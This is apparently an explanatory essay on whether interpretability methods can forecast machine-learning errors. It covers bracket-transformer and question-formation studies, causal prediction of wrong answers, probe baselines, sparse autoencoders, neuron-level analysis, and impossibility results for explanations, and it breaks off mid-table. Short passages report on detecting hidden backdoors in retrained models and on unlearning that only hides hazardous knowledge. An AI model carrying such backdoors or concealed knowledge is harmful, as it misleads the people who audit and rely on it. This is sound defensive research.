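Most language models are transformers, networks that break text into tokens (words, parts of words or single symbols) and process them in a series of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which pass information between tokens. For every token, a head divides a total weight of 1 among that token and the ones before it, and passes on more information from tokens with larger weights. A researcher can plot these weights to see which tokens get the most weight from a head.

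A probe can show whether the activations contain particular information. Ablation tests whether the network depends on a part by switching that part off, or holding its activity constant, and measuring how the output changes. The results can differ, as they did for the pathology model that contained information about the hospital but hardly depended on it.

### Two rules for the same brackets

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* tests whether people can predict how a network will handle new kinds of input after examining it only on familiar ones. The researchers trained 270 small transformers to label strings of brackets as valid or invalid. Half of the training strings were properly nested, such as `(())`, and the other half had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, such as `()))`.

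Two rules label all of these strings correctly. Let *o*(*j*) and *c*(*j*) be the numbers of opening and closing brackets in the first *j* positions of a string of length *n*.

- **Equal count:** a string is valid if *o*(*n*) = *c*(*n*).
- **Nesting:** a string is valid if *o*(*n*) = *c*(*n*) and *o*(*j*) ≥ *c*(*j*) at every position *j*.

The new strings had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, but in an order that breaks the nesting rule. One example is `())(`.

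| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | ( | ) | ) | ( |
| Opening minus closing brackets so far | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The number of opening brackets minus the number of closing brackets ends at 0, so the string is valid under the equal-count rule. But the difference falls to −1 at the third position, where a closing bracket has no earlier opening bracket to match, so the string is invalid under the nesting rule. A model's labels for such strings therefore show which rule it learned.

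All 270 models were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings, but their labels for the 1,000 new ones varied widely. Sixty-six models labelled every new string valid, and 28 labelled at least 90% of them invalid. Another 18 labelled the new strings by their first bracket alone. They can't have relied on that shortcut for the familiar strings, because it mislabels half of the invalid ones, so no test on familiar strings would have revealed it. The researchers suspect that the shortcut is a remnant of early training.

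To predict each model's rule, the researchers looked at how each attention head divided its weight from the end-of-string token among the brackets. In some heads, the weights separated the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones so far from all the others. For `()))`, such a head would give the third and fourth brackets either more weight than the first two or less. They called a head hierarchical if it did this for at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both kinds of position, and they expected models with a hierarchical head to follow the nesting rule.

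This prediction was usually right. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head labelled most of the new strings invalid. But only 68% of the models that labelled most new strings invalid had such a head, so the prediction missed the rest. No one-layer model had a hierarchical head or learned the nesting rule.

The researchers then fitted predictors to some of the models and tested them on others. The table gives the predictors' AUCs for identifying the models that follow the nesting rule.

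| Information about the model | AUC for new models with familiar training settings | AUC for models with unfamiliar training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it has a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics of its attention weights | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The settings were the number of layers, the number of heads and the strength of a penalty on large weights. For someone who had already seen models with the same settings, the settings predicted behaviour better than the internals did. The internals were more useful only for models with new settings, where the settings alone were little better than guessing. Predicting the behaviour of such models matters more in practice because developers keep changing how they train models, but an AUC of 0.73 still means many wrong predictions.

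Running a model on `())(` is a much easier way to find out which rule it has learned. Reading its internals is only worthwhile when nobody has thought of an input that would reveal the rule. In this experiment, the researchers knew both candidate rules and had built strings on which the two rules give different answers. They acknowledge that interpretable structure is harder to find when the possible behaviours are unknown. The experiment shows that a network's activity on familiar inputs can contain information about its behaviour on new ones, but an auditor who didn't know what to look for might not find it.

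The result did carry over to a second task, in which 79 larger transformers turned English statements into questions. A model can do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. Both rules turn "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?", but they give different questions for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". Models with a head that favoured the main clause's auxiliary in familiar sentences were more likely to move the right verb in new ones, with an AUC of 0.76.

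### Heads that work against the rule they predict

To test whether the hierarchical heads carry out the nesting rule, the researchers flattened the attention in every bracket model, so that each head gave equal weight to all the tokens it could draw on. They compared two types of hierarchical head. A violation-detecting head always puts more weight on positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones up to that point. A sign-matching head does so only if closing brackets also outnumber opening ones in the whole string, and otherwise favours the other positions. The new strings all have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so for `())(` a sign-matching head favours the first, second and fourth brackets.

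Flattening made models with violation-detecting heads worse at rejecting badly nested strings, as expected, but it made models with sign-matching heads better at it. The presence of sign-matching heads predicted that a model would follow the nesting rule, even though the heads themselves interfered with the rule. The researchers conjecture that these heads are a side effect of learning the rule, or that they malfunction on new strings.

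However, the finding depends on how the researchers sorted the heads. They used each head's behaviour on the new strings, which a forecaster would not have seen. About a quarter of the heads that matched signs on familiar strings switched to favouring violations on the new ones. When the researchers instead sorted the heads by behaviour on familiar strings, ablating either type tended to lower accuracy on new strings. So the heads a forecaster would have relied on did mostly seem to support the nesting rule.

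The question task is a clearer example of heads that predict behaviour without apparently causing it. Ablating these heads changed the models' behaviour on new sentences by less than one percentage point on average. The heads may still affect behaviour, because other parts of the network may compensate when they are removed. In the bracket models, flattening all the attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but it had large effects on new strings.

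A forecast can therefore succeed without an accurate account of what the heads do, but such an account matters for repairing the model. If a developer wants a model to follow the equal-count rule, removing violation-detecting heads might work, while removing sign-matching heads could have the opposite effect.

### Predicting which answers will be wrong

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict whether a language model's individual answers would be correct. They mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and tested whether predictors fitted to familiar questions still worked when the wording, language or format changed.

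In one task, the model says whether an item's price lies between two bounds. A correct procedure checks whether the price is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper bound, and answers yes if both are true. Huang and colleagues look for the part of the activations that carries the result of one of these checks. They copy activations from one question into the model while it processes another. If the model's answer then matches what the procedure would give using the first question's result for that check, they have found the right part.

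Their first method, counterfactual simulation, uses this part to judge the answer to a new question. A simplified example shows the steps.

1. The model processes a question in an unfamiliar format, such as whether an item at 2 lira costs between 3 and 8 lira. The item is below the lower bound.
2. The researcher copies the activations that should carry this result into the model as it processes an ordinary question that it gets right, such as whether $4 is between $2 and $6.
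3. If the copied activations really do mean "below the lower bound", the answer to the ordinary question should change from yes to no.
4. The researcher repeats this with other ordinary questions. The more often the answer changes as expected, the more likely it is that the model answered the new question correctly.

The second method, value probing, takes less computation. The researcher trains a simple classifier on familiar questions to identify the intermediate result, such as "below" or "not below", from the same activations. For a new question, the score is the classifier's confidence. If the activations fall between the two values, or far from both, the method predicts a wrong answer. Neither method needs examples of wrong answers for training.

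The table gives AUCs for one change to each of the five tasks. The confidence column uses the best of the four versions Huang and colleagues tried. The ordinary probe learned to separate right from wrong answers from activations at the question's last token.

| Change to the questions | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
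| Prices in a different currency format | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| Names from another language, in a task about who receives something | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| Different worked examples before a factual question | 90% → 78% | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.652 | 0.931 |
| Distracting text added to an exam question | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
| A reworded instruction | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.649 | 0.772 |

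Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten changes tested. Its advantage was less consistent on familiar questions. On the exam questions, for example, it scored 0.785, while confidence scored 0.810. This matches the earlier studies in which internals barely improved on outward signals, and suggests that looking inside helps most when the inputs change.

Value probing did less well, scoring below plain confidence in three of the table's five rows. Moving the ordinary probe gives better evidence that causal role matters. When Huang and colleagues trained it on the activations that carry the intermediate result, it did better than, or about as well as, it did at the last token in all ten tests. For names from another language, its AUC rose from 0.607 to 0.806.

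The main limitation of counterfactual simulation is that someone must already know how the model solves the task. The exam questions cover subjects from law to algebra and share little except their multiple-choice format, so the model may have hardly any common procedure to find. The method also has to run the model on each new question, and then again for every ordinary question it uses. A company could use it to flag doubtful answers as they arrive, but not to list in advance the kinds of question the model will get wrong.

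### Whether a predictor has to be a cause

The two studies seem to disagree because they made different comparisons. The bracket study compared many models to see which rule each had learned. Heads predicted the rule, though they may not carry it out. A head can be a good sign of a rule if the two usually develop together, whatever the head does. Huang and colleagues compared many questions given to a single model to see whether its usual procedure still worked on each one. The best predictors were the activations that help produce the answer, because activations that play no part in the procedure are a less reliable guide to whether it works.

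Together, the studies suggest that a causal role is neither necessary nor sufficient for prediction. Huang and colleagues found that some activations in early layers strongly affected the output but predicted correctness poorly. They think the model computes these values easily whether or not it then answers correctly. In the price task, a model might always represent the item's price and still compare it wrongly with the bounds.

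A hospital or company usually has one model to check rather than 270 similar ones, so it can't easily learn which heads tend to accompany which rules. The causal approach is therefore more useful to it, if the task is simple enough for someone to work out the procedure.

Causal analysis can also help people design an input that will make a model fail. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* cites work from 2026 by Gurnee and colleagues on how a language model performs a counting task. After inspecting the attention patterns, they predicted a specific way the model would fail and confirmed it by constructing an input that works like a visual illusion on the model. This is a genuine error forecast, but as with the apartment designed to fool a pricing model, finding one weakness doesn't show how many others remain.

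### What a good probe score can hide

A probe can score well because the input already gives the answer away. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each score with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is how well a predictor does from simple properties of the input, such as its letters and words, without using the network's activations. The ceiling is the best possible score from the full input. The share of the gap that the probe covers is

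*U* = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Garg applied this to several well-known claims about language models, setting the ceiling to 1. Two of the claims concern a network trained on lists of moves in Othello, a board game in which a move can flip the opponent's discs. For both, the floor is based on who placed each disc, ignoring flips.

| What the probe tries to read | Floor | Probe's accuracy | *U* |
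|---|---|---|---|
| Othello discs as black or white | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| Othello discs as "mine" or "theirs" | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Whether a translation is correct, after training on number comparisons | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.94 |

A predictor that never simulates a flip does better than 0.74, so that accuracy is weak evidence that the network keeps track of the board. The other two results hold up well, but the results for probes that read a user's age, gender, education or social status from a conversation do not. Those probes scored 0.94 to 0.98, while predictors using only the words of the conversations scored 0.92 to 0.98.

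A probe that picks out a network's wrong answers may only be detecting long or obscure questions, which a predictor could do from the question's text alone, without access to the network. Huang and colleagues compare confidence and several kinds of probe, but they don't include a text-only predictor.

Probe scores are also hard to compare between familiar and unfamiliar data, because the highest achievable score can change with the data. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of simulated studies, then changed the data so that random error hid more of the true differences between studies. One probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the highest achievable score fell from 0.82 to 0.47, so the probe reached a slightly larger share of the maximum than before. The networks' prediction errors still grew 12 to 15 times, so a network can keep extracting most of the available information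 while its outputs get much worse.

### Dictionaries that change with the data

A researcher using a probe has to choose which concept to look for, but a sparse autoencoder is meant to find the concepts itself. It is a second network, trained to convert a model's activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and to approximately reconstruct the activations from that list. Ideally, each entry stands for one concept. Researchers usually call these entries features, but they are different from input features such as a patient's age.

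In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder with about 34 million entries on the activations of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. One entry was active at mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and others at deception or errors in code. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active for each token. The rebuilt activations captured at least 65% of the variation in the originals, so a forecast based on the entries could miss up to 35% of it, including information the model was using. Templeton and colleagues also warn against inferring too much from an entry for lying, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different.

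The entries also depend on the text used to train the autoencoder. Lee and colleagues describe a case in which researchers found an entry for refusing harmful requests when they used text formatted as chats, but not when they used ordinary web pages. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, add that two autoencoders can learn different entries even when they differ only in their random starting numbers. A forecast based on one dictionary might therefore not be possible with another.

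Lee and colleagues use an invented translation model to show why this makes errors hard to forecast. Suppose that every doctor in the training text is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that is active for doctors is then also active for men, and nobody can tell from the training text whether it detects the profession or the gender. The difference appears only in a new kind of sentence, such as one about a woman who is a doctor. The model will use masculine Spanish words for her if the neuron detects the profession, but not if it detects gender.

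They rate four families of methods against their three standards. Sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility, while probes pass on it and might meet the other two standards. Models built around concepts that experts have labelled make falsifiable claims but fail on prediction. Attention patterns fail on all three. Their rating on prediction looks too harsh, because attention patterns did predict which rule the bracket models followed. But some heads changed their behaviour on new strings, which supports the failing rating on reproducibility.

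Biderman and colleagues want researchers to explain how training produces a behaviour, not just predict it. They describe most mechanistic interpretability as still descriptive, and note that most studies examine one model at one moment in its training. In their view, a predictor that explains nothing can succeed but remains opaque. Relying on such a predictor is risky even for someone who only needs to avoid errors. In the bracket study, training settings alone gave the best predictions until the researchers tried settings that the predictor had not seen.

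### The case against taking networks apart

The sceptical essay in AI Frontiers argues that large networks are like weather and living things, which scientists study through overall patterns instead of tracing every component. A large model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation has to be short enough for a person to hold in mind. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, developers could presumably have built a far smaller model. Any short explanation therefore leaves things out, probably the unusual cases where no simple rule works, and dangerous failures often happen in those cases.

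This argument is a convincing objection to complete explanations, and mathematical results on the limits of such explanations support it. It is a weaker objection to forecasting one particular error. The rule "ink means malignant" omits nearly everything about how a network classifies skin lesions, yet it correctly predicts that the network will miss cancers in patients who arrive without ink. The objection still applies fully to Amodei's hope of setting a limit on every possible error.

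The essay also relies on the field's record up to May 2025. Researchers at DeepMind spent months identifying the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that handled one task, but those parts explained the behaviour less well when the task's format changed slightly. In another test, sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, and Google DeepMind then gave them a lower priority. The first case is more troubling for error forecasting, because a forecast would be useful precisely when the format changes.

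The essay instead recommends starting from patterns of activity across many neurons and what those patterns mean at a higher level. Huang and colleagues' methods partly fit this approach, because they start with a description of the whole task and search for a pattern that matches it, without explaining each neuron.

### Neurons with one main job

Much of the pessimism about interpreting neural networks began with neurons that seemed to respond to several unrelated things. One well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers concluded that networks use the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts, so many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders.

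In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this conclusion was largely mistaken. He estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of a model's neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. He now thinks neurons look muddled mostly because they grow from detecting one idea to detecting a related one as well. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", in which those letters aren't next to each other.

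Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and how weak an activation must be for a researcher to ignore it. For instance, a neuron for the *Titanic* also activates weakly for other voyages and for steam engines.

Other studies in 2026 reached similar conclusions. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that researchers can describe a computation with about as few neurons as sparse-autoencoder entries. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic, looked at what a neuron adds to the output as well as what makes it active. For example, one neuron is active for two unrelated topics, a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds the word "John" for both. A neuron added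 two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

Critics doubt that a network is understood just because its neurons are readable. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's inner workings. His figure may not contradict Cammarata's, because a person could know the meaning of nearly every word in a legal code and still have little idea how a court would decide a complicated case.

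inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons a model must keep active for each token to leave its predictions almost unchanged. Across four families of open models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it still needed about 20 times as many per token. Individual neurons may be readable at every size, then, while the amount of reading keeps growing.

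### What readable neurons would let someone forecast

Readable neurons would be most useful for finding learned relationships that will mislead the network. An auditor who found a neuron for surgical ink in the skin-lesion network could predict the missed cancers even if nobody had thought of ink beforehand, as a probe would require. The auditor would still need to trace the neuron's effect through later layers, because later neurons can cancel or reverse it, whereas a term in an additive model adds the same number of points regardless of the other terms.

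Predicting individual wrong answers is harder, because many neurons contribute to each one. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons mostly represent related concepts. If a model needs 10,000 neurons to process a token and researchers can't explain 3% of them, each token involves 300 unexplained neurons, any of which might affect the answer.

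Descriptions of neurons may fail on new kinds of input. Researchers write them by looking at text that activates a neuron, usually focusing on the strongest activations. An unfamiliar input could activate many neurons weakly, and the descriptions are least certain for weak activations. Someone who had seen the "do it yourself" neuron only at an early stage would not have guessed that it would later respond to a phrase without the letters "iy".

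In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) describe neurons as predictable. They predict when a neuron will be active, which is a good test of the neuron's description but doesn't test whether someone can predict the model's mistakes. Similarly, participants who learned to predict the apartment model's prices did not become better at correcting them.

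In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron in a retrained model with the same neuron in the original. This helped an auditor find behaviours that the researchers had hidden in the retrained model. Some were backdoors, which make a model misbehave when a particular trigger appears in the input. An auditor who identifies the trigger can predict how the model will behave on inputs that ordinary testing would probably never include. But the method requires the original model, and it looks for behaviours added in retraining, not for ordinary mistakes that were already there.

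The same study found that most of the methods it tested for making a model forget hazardous knowledge appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. This suggests, as test scores alone would not, that some unusual input may bring the knowledge back. The neurons were less useful for everyday detection of harmful text, where they did better than keyword searches but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples.

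Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from the goal of explaining a whole network. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026) reports that the team now concentrates on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 18 months. One reason is that newer models solve more tasks without writing out their reasoning, so people can catch fewer problems by reading what a model writes. The team wants to inspect activations to detect misbehaviour as it happens and to trace its causes afterwards. Such detection would be valuable even if nobody could have predicted the misbehaviour, but it is a more modest aim than Amodei's hope of setting bounds on a model's errors in advance.

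## Why no single design has every property called interpretable

Anthropic's team moved away from explaining whole networks for practical reasons. Other researchers have proved that no method can achieve some goals of this kind, because certain desirable properties are incompatible. Someone choosing a model therefore has to decide which property to give up, and the best choice depends on which errors they need to predict.

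### Ranking correlated features

Suppose a bank trains a credit model on applicants' income and debt ratio, the share of income that goes to debt payments. The two features are strongly correlated, so a model can do well by relying mainly on either. The bank wants to rank the model's features by importance, and wants the ranking to have three properties.

- **Faithful:** a feature that matters more in the model ranks higher.
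- **Stable:** the ranking stays the same when the bank retrains the model.
- **Complete:** every pair of features has an order, with no ties. (Bilodeau and colleagues use the same word for attributions that add up to the prediction.)

*The Attribution Impossibility* proves that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if equally good models disagree about which feature matters more. Suppose one model relies more on income, and another, retrained with a different random seed, relies more on the debt ratio. A complete ranking has to put one of these features first, and a stable ranking has to keep the same order for both models, so the ranking is unfaithful to one of them. The proof takes four lines, and the researchers checked it by computer.

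Such disagreement requires the features to be about equally useful as well as correlated. In the paper's test on simulated applicants, income and debt ratio switched order only 8% of the time despite a correlation of 0.99, although the paper's introduction describes each coming first in about half of retrainings. Income and credit score, with a correlation of 0.98, never switched, because one clearly mattered more. But in real breast cancer data, the perimeter and area of the largest cell nuclei also had a correlation of 0.98 and switched 48% of the time.

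To see how common the problem is, the researchers trained 20 boosted-tree models with different random seeds on each of 77 public datasets. They called a dataset unstable if, for any pair of correlated features, the two features appeared in their less common order in more than 10% of the models. By that standard, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable. One such pair is enough, so datasets with many features are more likely to qualify. Of the datasets with at least 20 features, 93% were unstable, compared with 35% of the rest.

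The researchers call 68% conservative because 20 models can miss an unstable pair. But chance can also make a fairly stable pair count as unstable. A pair that switches in 5% of models has about an 8% chance of switching in at least three of 20. A dataset with 50 such pairs would almost certainly count as unstable if the pairs behaved independently.

A readable model can still be unstable. Lasso, a common way to fit sparse linear models, tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and give the others a weight of zero. A bank can read those weights exactly, but retraining the model on slightly different applicants may change which feature it keeps.

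In boosted trees the imbalance is milder. If the first tree uses income, it captures much of the information the two features share, so later trees gain less from using the debt ratio. The paper's theory predicts that at a correlation of 0.9, trees will use the favoured feature 5.3 times as often as the other. In its experiments the ratio was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth. The trees of a random forest train independently, so the two importances become nearly equal as the number of trees grows, and although their order can still switch, the switch matters less.

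Neural networks were less stable than boosted trees. In the breast cancer data, 87% of all feature pairs switched order in more than 10% of the networks, compared with 37% for boosted trees. Little of this instability came from the approximations used to compute SHAP values. When the researchers recomputed the values 20 times for one fixed network, only 11% of pairs switched order in more than 10% of the recomputations.

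A bank can make its feature ranking repeatable by turning off random sampling in training. In one test, this made all 50 models rank the features identically. But the order may still be arbitrary, and it can change with the data. Training on different random subsets of the same patients made the rankings vary again.

### Averaging many models

The paper's solution gives up completeness. The bank trains many models, averages each feature's importance across them, and reports two features as tied if the remaining difference is too small to trust. In data on German borrowers, averaging importance across 25 models reduced switching between one pair of features from 40% to zero.

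Closely matched features need more models to rank consistently. The two measurements of cell nuclei still switched order 30% of the time when averaged over 25 models. The paper reports no switching for averages of 50, but the researchers had trained only 50 models, so they were probably comparing the same average with itself. Their formula suggests that about 120 models are needed to reduce the rate to 5%.

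An average also describes what models of this kind tend to learn, which may differ from what the lender's current model does. The paper's simulation used 10,000 loan applications in which salary, bonuses and other kinds of income were correlated. For 43% of the refused applicants, the main reason for refusal depended on which of 25 models the lender used. Averaging gave every applicant a stable reason, and the paper recommends it for the notices that US lenders must send. That is hard to reconcile with the requirement that lenders accurately describe the factors they considered, because the main reason in an average over 25 models can be a factor that the lender's own model barely used.

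The paper recommends debugging a model in use with that model's own SHAP values, but warns that they may change after retraining. The same applies to forecasting errors, because a forecast is also about a particular model. A bank that knows its current model relies heavily on income can predict errors for applicants who misreport their income, even if next year's model will rely on the debt ratio.

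### Complete explanations of complex behaviour

A ranking leaves out most of what a model does. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) examines whether an explanation could leave out nothing and still be readable. It proves that four conditions can't all hold: the AI works in a complex environment, it performs well, its explanation is short, and the explanation is completely faithful. An explanation is completely faithful here if a computer with fixed rules for reading it could calculate the probability of every possible output from it, to any precision.

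The proof uses two measures. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an output is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. The digits 01 repeated a million times have low complexity because a one-line program prints them, while a million random digits have high complexity because probably no program much shorter than the digits can print them. *Perplexity*, as Suzuki and Wang define it, is 1 divided by the probability the model gave to the right output. Its logarithm measures in bits how far the model was from predicting that output. If the model gave it a probability of 1/8, the perplexity is 8 and the log perplexity is 3 bits.

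For an input *x* with the right output *y*, the inequality is

−log₂ *Q*(*y*|*x*) + *ℓ* + 2 log₂(*ℓ* + 1) ≥ *C*(*y*|*x*) + *c*.

Here *Q*(*y*|*x*) is the probability the model gives to *y*, so the first term is the log perplexity. The symbol *ℓ* is the length of the explanation in bits, and *C*(*y*|*x*) is the complexity of *y* for a program that already has *x*. The constant *c* doesn't depend on the model or the input. Roughly, the log perplexity plus the length of the explanation must be at least the complexity of the right output.

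This is because a complete explanation can serve as a compression method. Anyone who has it can calculate how likely each output is, and so can give likely outputs short codes. The explanation and the code for an output *y* together make a program that prints *y*, so their combined length is at least that of the shortest program that prints *y*.

For example, suppose someone asks a model to list the phone numbers of a town's 1,000 residents in alphabetical order by name, and each number is seven random digits. The list has 7,000 digits and a complexity of about 23,250 bits. The table ignores the constant.

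| What the model knows | Log perplexity (bits) | Minimum length of a complete explanation (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| No numbers, so it guesses every digit | 23,250 | No minimum |
| Half the numbers | 11,630 | About 11,600 |
| All the numbers | 0 | About 23,200 |

The statement "every digit is equally likely" completely explains the model that only guesses. A complete explanation of the model that gets every number right must contain the numbers in some form, which takes at least 3,300 characters of plain text.

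### How far the inequality reaches

A program can always print an output by quoting it in full, so an output's complexity is never much greater than its length. For a chatbot's one-page answer, the inequality can't require an explanation much longer than a page, which people can easily read.

Suzuki and Wang point out that a model's code and weights are a complete explanation of it, which shows that complete explanations can be unreadable. A small language model with 7 billion weights, compressed to 4 bits each, takes up 28 billion bits, which would take about seven years to read day and night at a normal speed. But this figure is the size of the weights, and the inequality doesn't rule out a shorter explanation. The same reasoning gives a large minimum only if we treat many outputs as a single long one. For example, if a model can output the phone numbers for 10,000 towns, a complete explanation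 needs about 230 million bits.

Nobody can calculate the minimum for a real chatbot, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Suzuki and Wang hypothesize that language has high complexity. Their evidence is that computers wrote text poorly until developers built very large models.

The inequality rules out nothing for a yes-or-no model, such as one that predicts whether a pneumonia patient will die. A very short program can print either answer, so each answer's complexity is a small constant. The unspecified negative constant *c* can cancel that complexity.

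One could treat the outcomes of a million patients as one output, as with the towns. Suppose 10% of them die and nothing in their records indicates which ones. The list of outcomes then has a complexity of about 469,000 bits. But a model that gives everyone a 10% risk has a log perplexity of about the same, so under the inequality its explanation can be as short as "everyone has a 10% risk". Random outcomes therefore don't require a long explanation, which is needed only if the model has learned a lot of detail that no short rule can reproduce. This is consistent with Rudin's claim that simple models often do as well as complex ones on noisy data.

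Length is also the only aspect of readability that the proof covers. A 200-character program would count as a short explanation even if it took a century to run and nobody could simulate it by hand. Shortness is necessary for an explanation to be readable, but not sufficient.

The inequality doesn't apply to partial explanations, and Suzuki and Wang recommend explaining only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use. For example, a lender's guarantee that an extra missed payment never improves the score is short and true of every applicant. The theorem also doesn't cover explanations that are nearly but not completely faithful, which Suzuki and Wang leave to future work.

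### A simpler rule must differ somewhere

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proves a result that does apply to yes-or-no models. Rao treats an explanation as a second, simpler model that approximates the first, and measures the complexity of each by the length of the shortest program that computes its output for every input. An explanation less complex than the model must disagree with it on at least one input. If they agreed on every input, the explanation's shortest program would also compute the model's outputs, so the model couldn't be more complex.

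This resembles Rudin's objection that a perfectly faithful explanation would be the model itself, but Rao's measure is the shortest possible program, which may be far shorter than the one a developer has. If a network with a million weights has learned only "ink means malignant", that sentence explains it perfectly.

The theorem guarantees only one disagreement between a model and a simple explanation of it. A model with 30 yes-or-no features has about a billion possible inputs, and the explanation could match it on all but one of them. Where the two disagree, the explanation may also give better advice. If a pneumonia model lowers its risk estimate for patients with asthma and a simpler rule raises it, the rule is unfaithful to the model but safer for deciding whom to send home.

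Rao also examines how the length of an explanation can grow with the number of features. If a model's output changes gradually, one can describe it approximately by dividing each feature into ten ranges and listing an output for every combination. That takes 100 entries for two features and 10 billion for ten. Many models need far fewer. A ten-feature additive model needs only ten lists of ten numbers, because its features don't interact. Rao claims that every gradually changing model needs an explanation of at least a certain length, which also depends on the number of features. This can't be right, because a model that gives every patient a 10% risk needs only one number, however many features the records contain.

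Rao concludes that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error. That is a problem for any law that demands an accurate account of a whole complex model. Explaining a single decision is easier, because the explanation has to be accurate only for similar cases. Suppose a model predicts a 20% risk for a patient, and its prediction changes by at most 1 percentage point per year of age. Then "about 20%" is accurate to within 5 points for otherwise identical patients up to five years older or younger.

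### Explaining each decision and hiding the model

Some companies want to explain individual decisions without revealing the whole model. A lender may fear that a competitor will submit many invented applications and use the answers, and especially the reasons, to train a copy of its model. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) describes a way to do this for models made of rules, where an applicant is refused if they meet all the conditions of any one rule. The paper also shows that additive models with stepped curves, common in credit scoring, can be converted to this form.

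Suppose one rule refuses everyone with an income below $5,000. Quoting it to a 19-year-old applicant would reveal the model's decision for everyone else the rule covers. The method instead adds conditions that the applicant also meets, so the stated reason might be "income below $5,000 and age 20 or under". Zhong, Chen and Rudin count this explanation as faithful because the model does refuse everyone who fits it. The method chooses the extra conditions so that the explanation covers as few people in the training data as possible, within a length limit. It reuses an old explanation whenever one fits a new applicant.

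Zhong, Chen and Rudin defend this definition by noting that the lender could split its rule into two, one for applicants aged 20 or under and one for older applicants, without changing any decision. The explanation would then quote one of the rules exactly. That is logically sound, but the 19-year-old might reasonably conclude that the lender will approve the loan in two years, and it won't. Rerunning the model with only the applicant's age changed would show that age made no difference. A lender that gave this reason might also struggle to show that it had accurately described the factors it considered.

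The lender's staff can therefore read every rule and look for ones that will mislead. Outsiders get a true statement about each refusal but can't inspect the whole model, so they can't reliably find a bad rule before it affects someone. Rudin's earlier criticism of COMPAS was partly about this kind of secrecy. Applicants get better reasons than people scored by COMPAS do, but an outside auditor would still need access to the model.

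### Questions that take too long to answer

Choosing the best extra conditions is an NP-hard problem, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. But Zhong and colleagues report that standard software usually solves it in seconds, so worst-case difficulty need not make the problem hard for the models people actually build.

The same distinction applies to additive models. Suppose a hospital has an additive model with 46 yes-or-no features and wants to know what share of all possible patients the model would rate as high-risk. There are about 70 trillion combinations of features, and no known method gives an exact answer quickly for every model of this form. But if the hospital rounds each feature's points to two decimal places, a computer can add one feature at a time and count how many combinations lead to each total. If every total lies between −20 and 20, there are only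 4,001 possible totals to track, and the calculation takes well under a second.

The pair terms that make an additive model more accurate can also make its highest possible score harder to find, even though every term is still visible. Without pair terms, that score is the sum of the highest points on the curves, which a doctor could read off the graphs. With them, the value of one feature that raises the score most can depend on the values of others. If there are many overlapping pairs, finding the highest score is NP-hard, and rounding doesn't help. The pneumonia model has only ten pair terms, so the search would probably be manageable.

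### What each design gives up

The table compares five common designs. The last three rows rate how well people can make each kind of error forecast by reading the model, its SHAP values or its internals.

| | Sparse linear model | Rule list | Additive model | Boosted trees with SHAP | Neural network with internal analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
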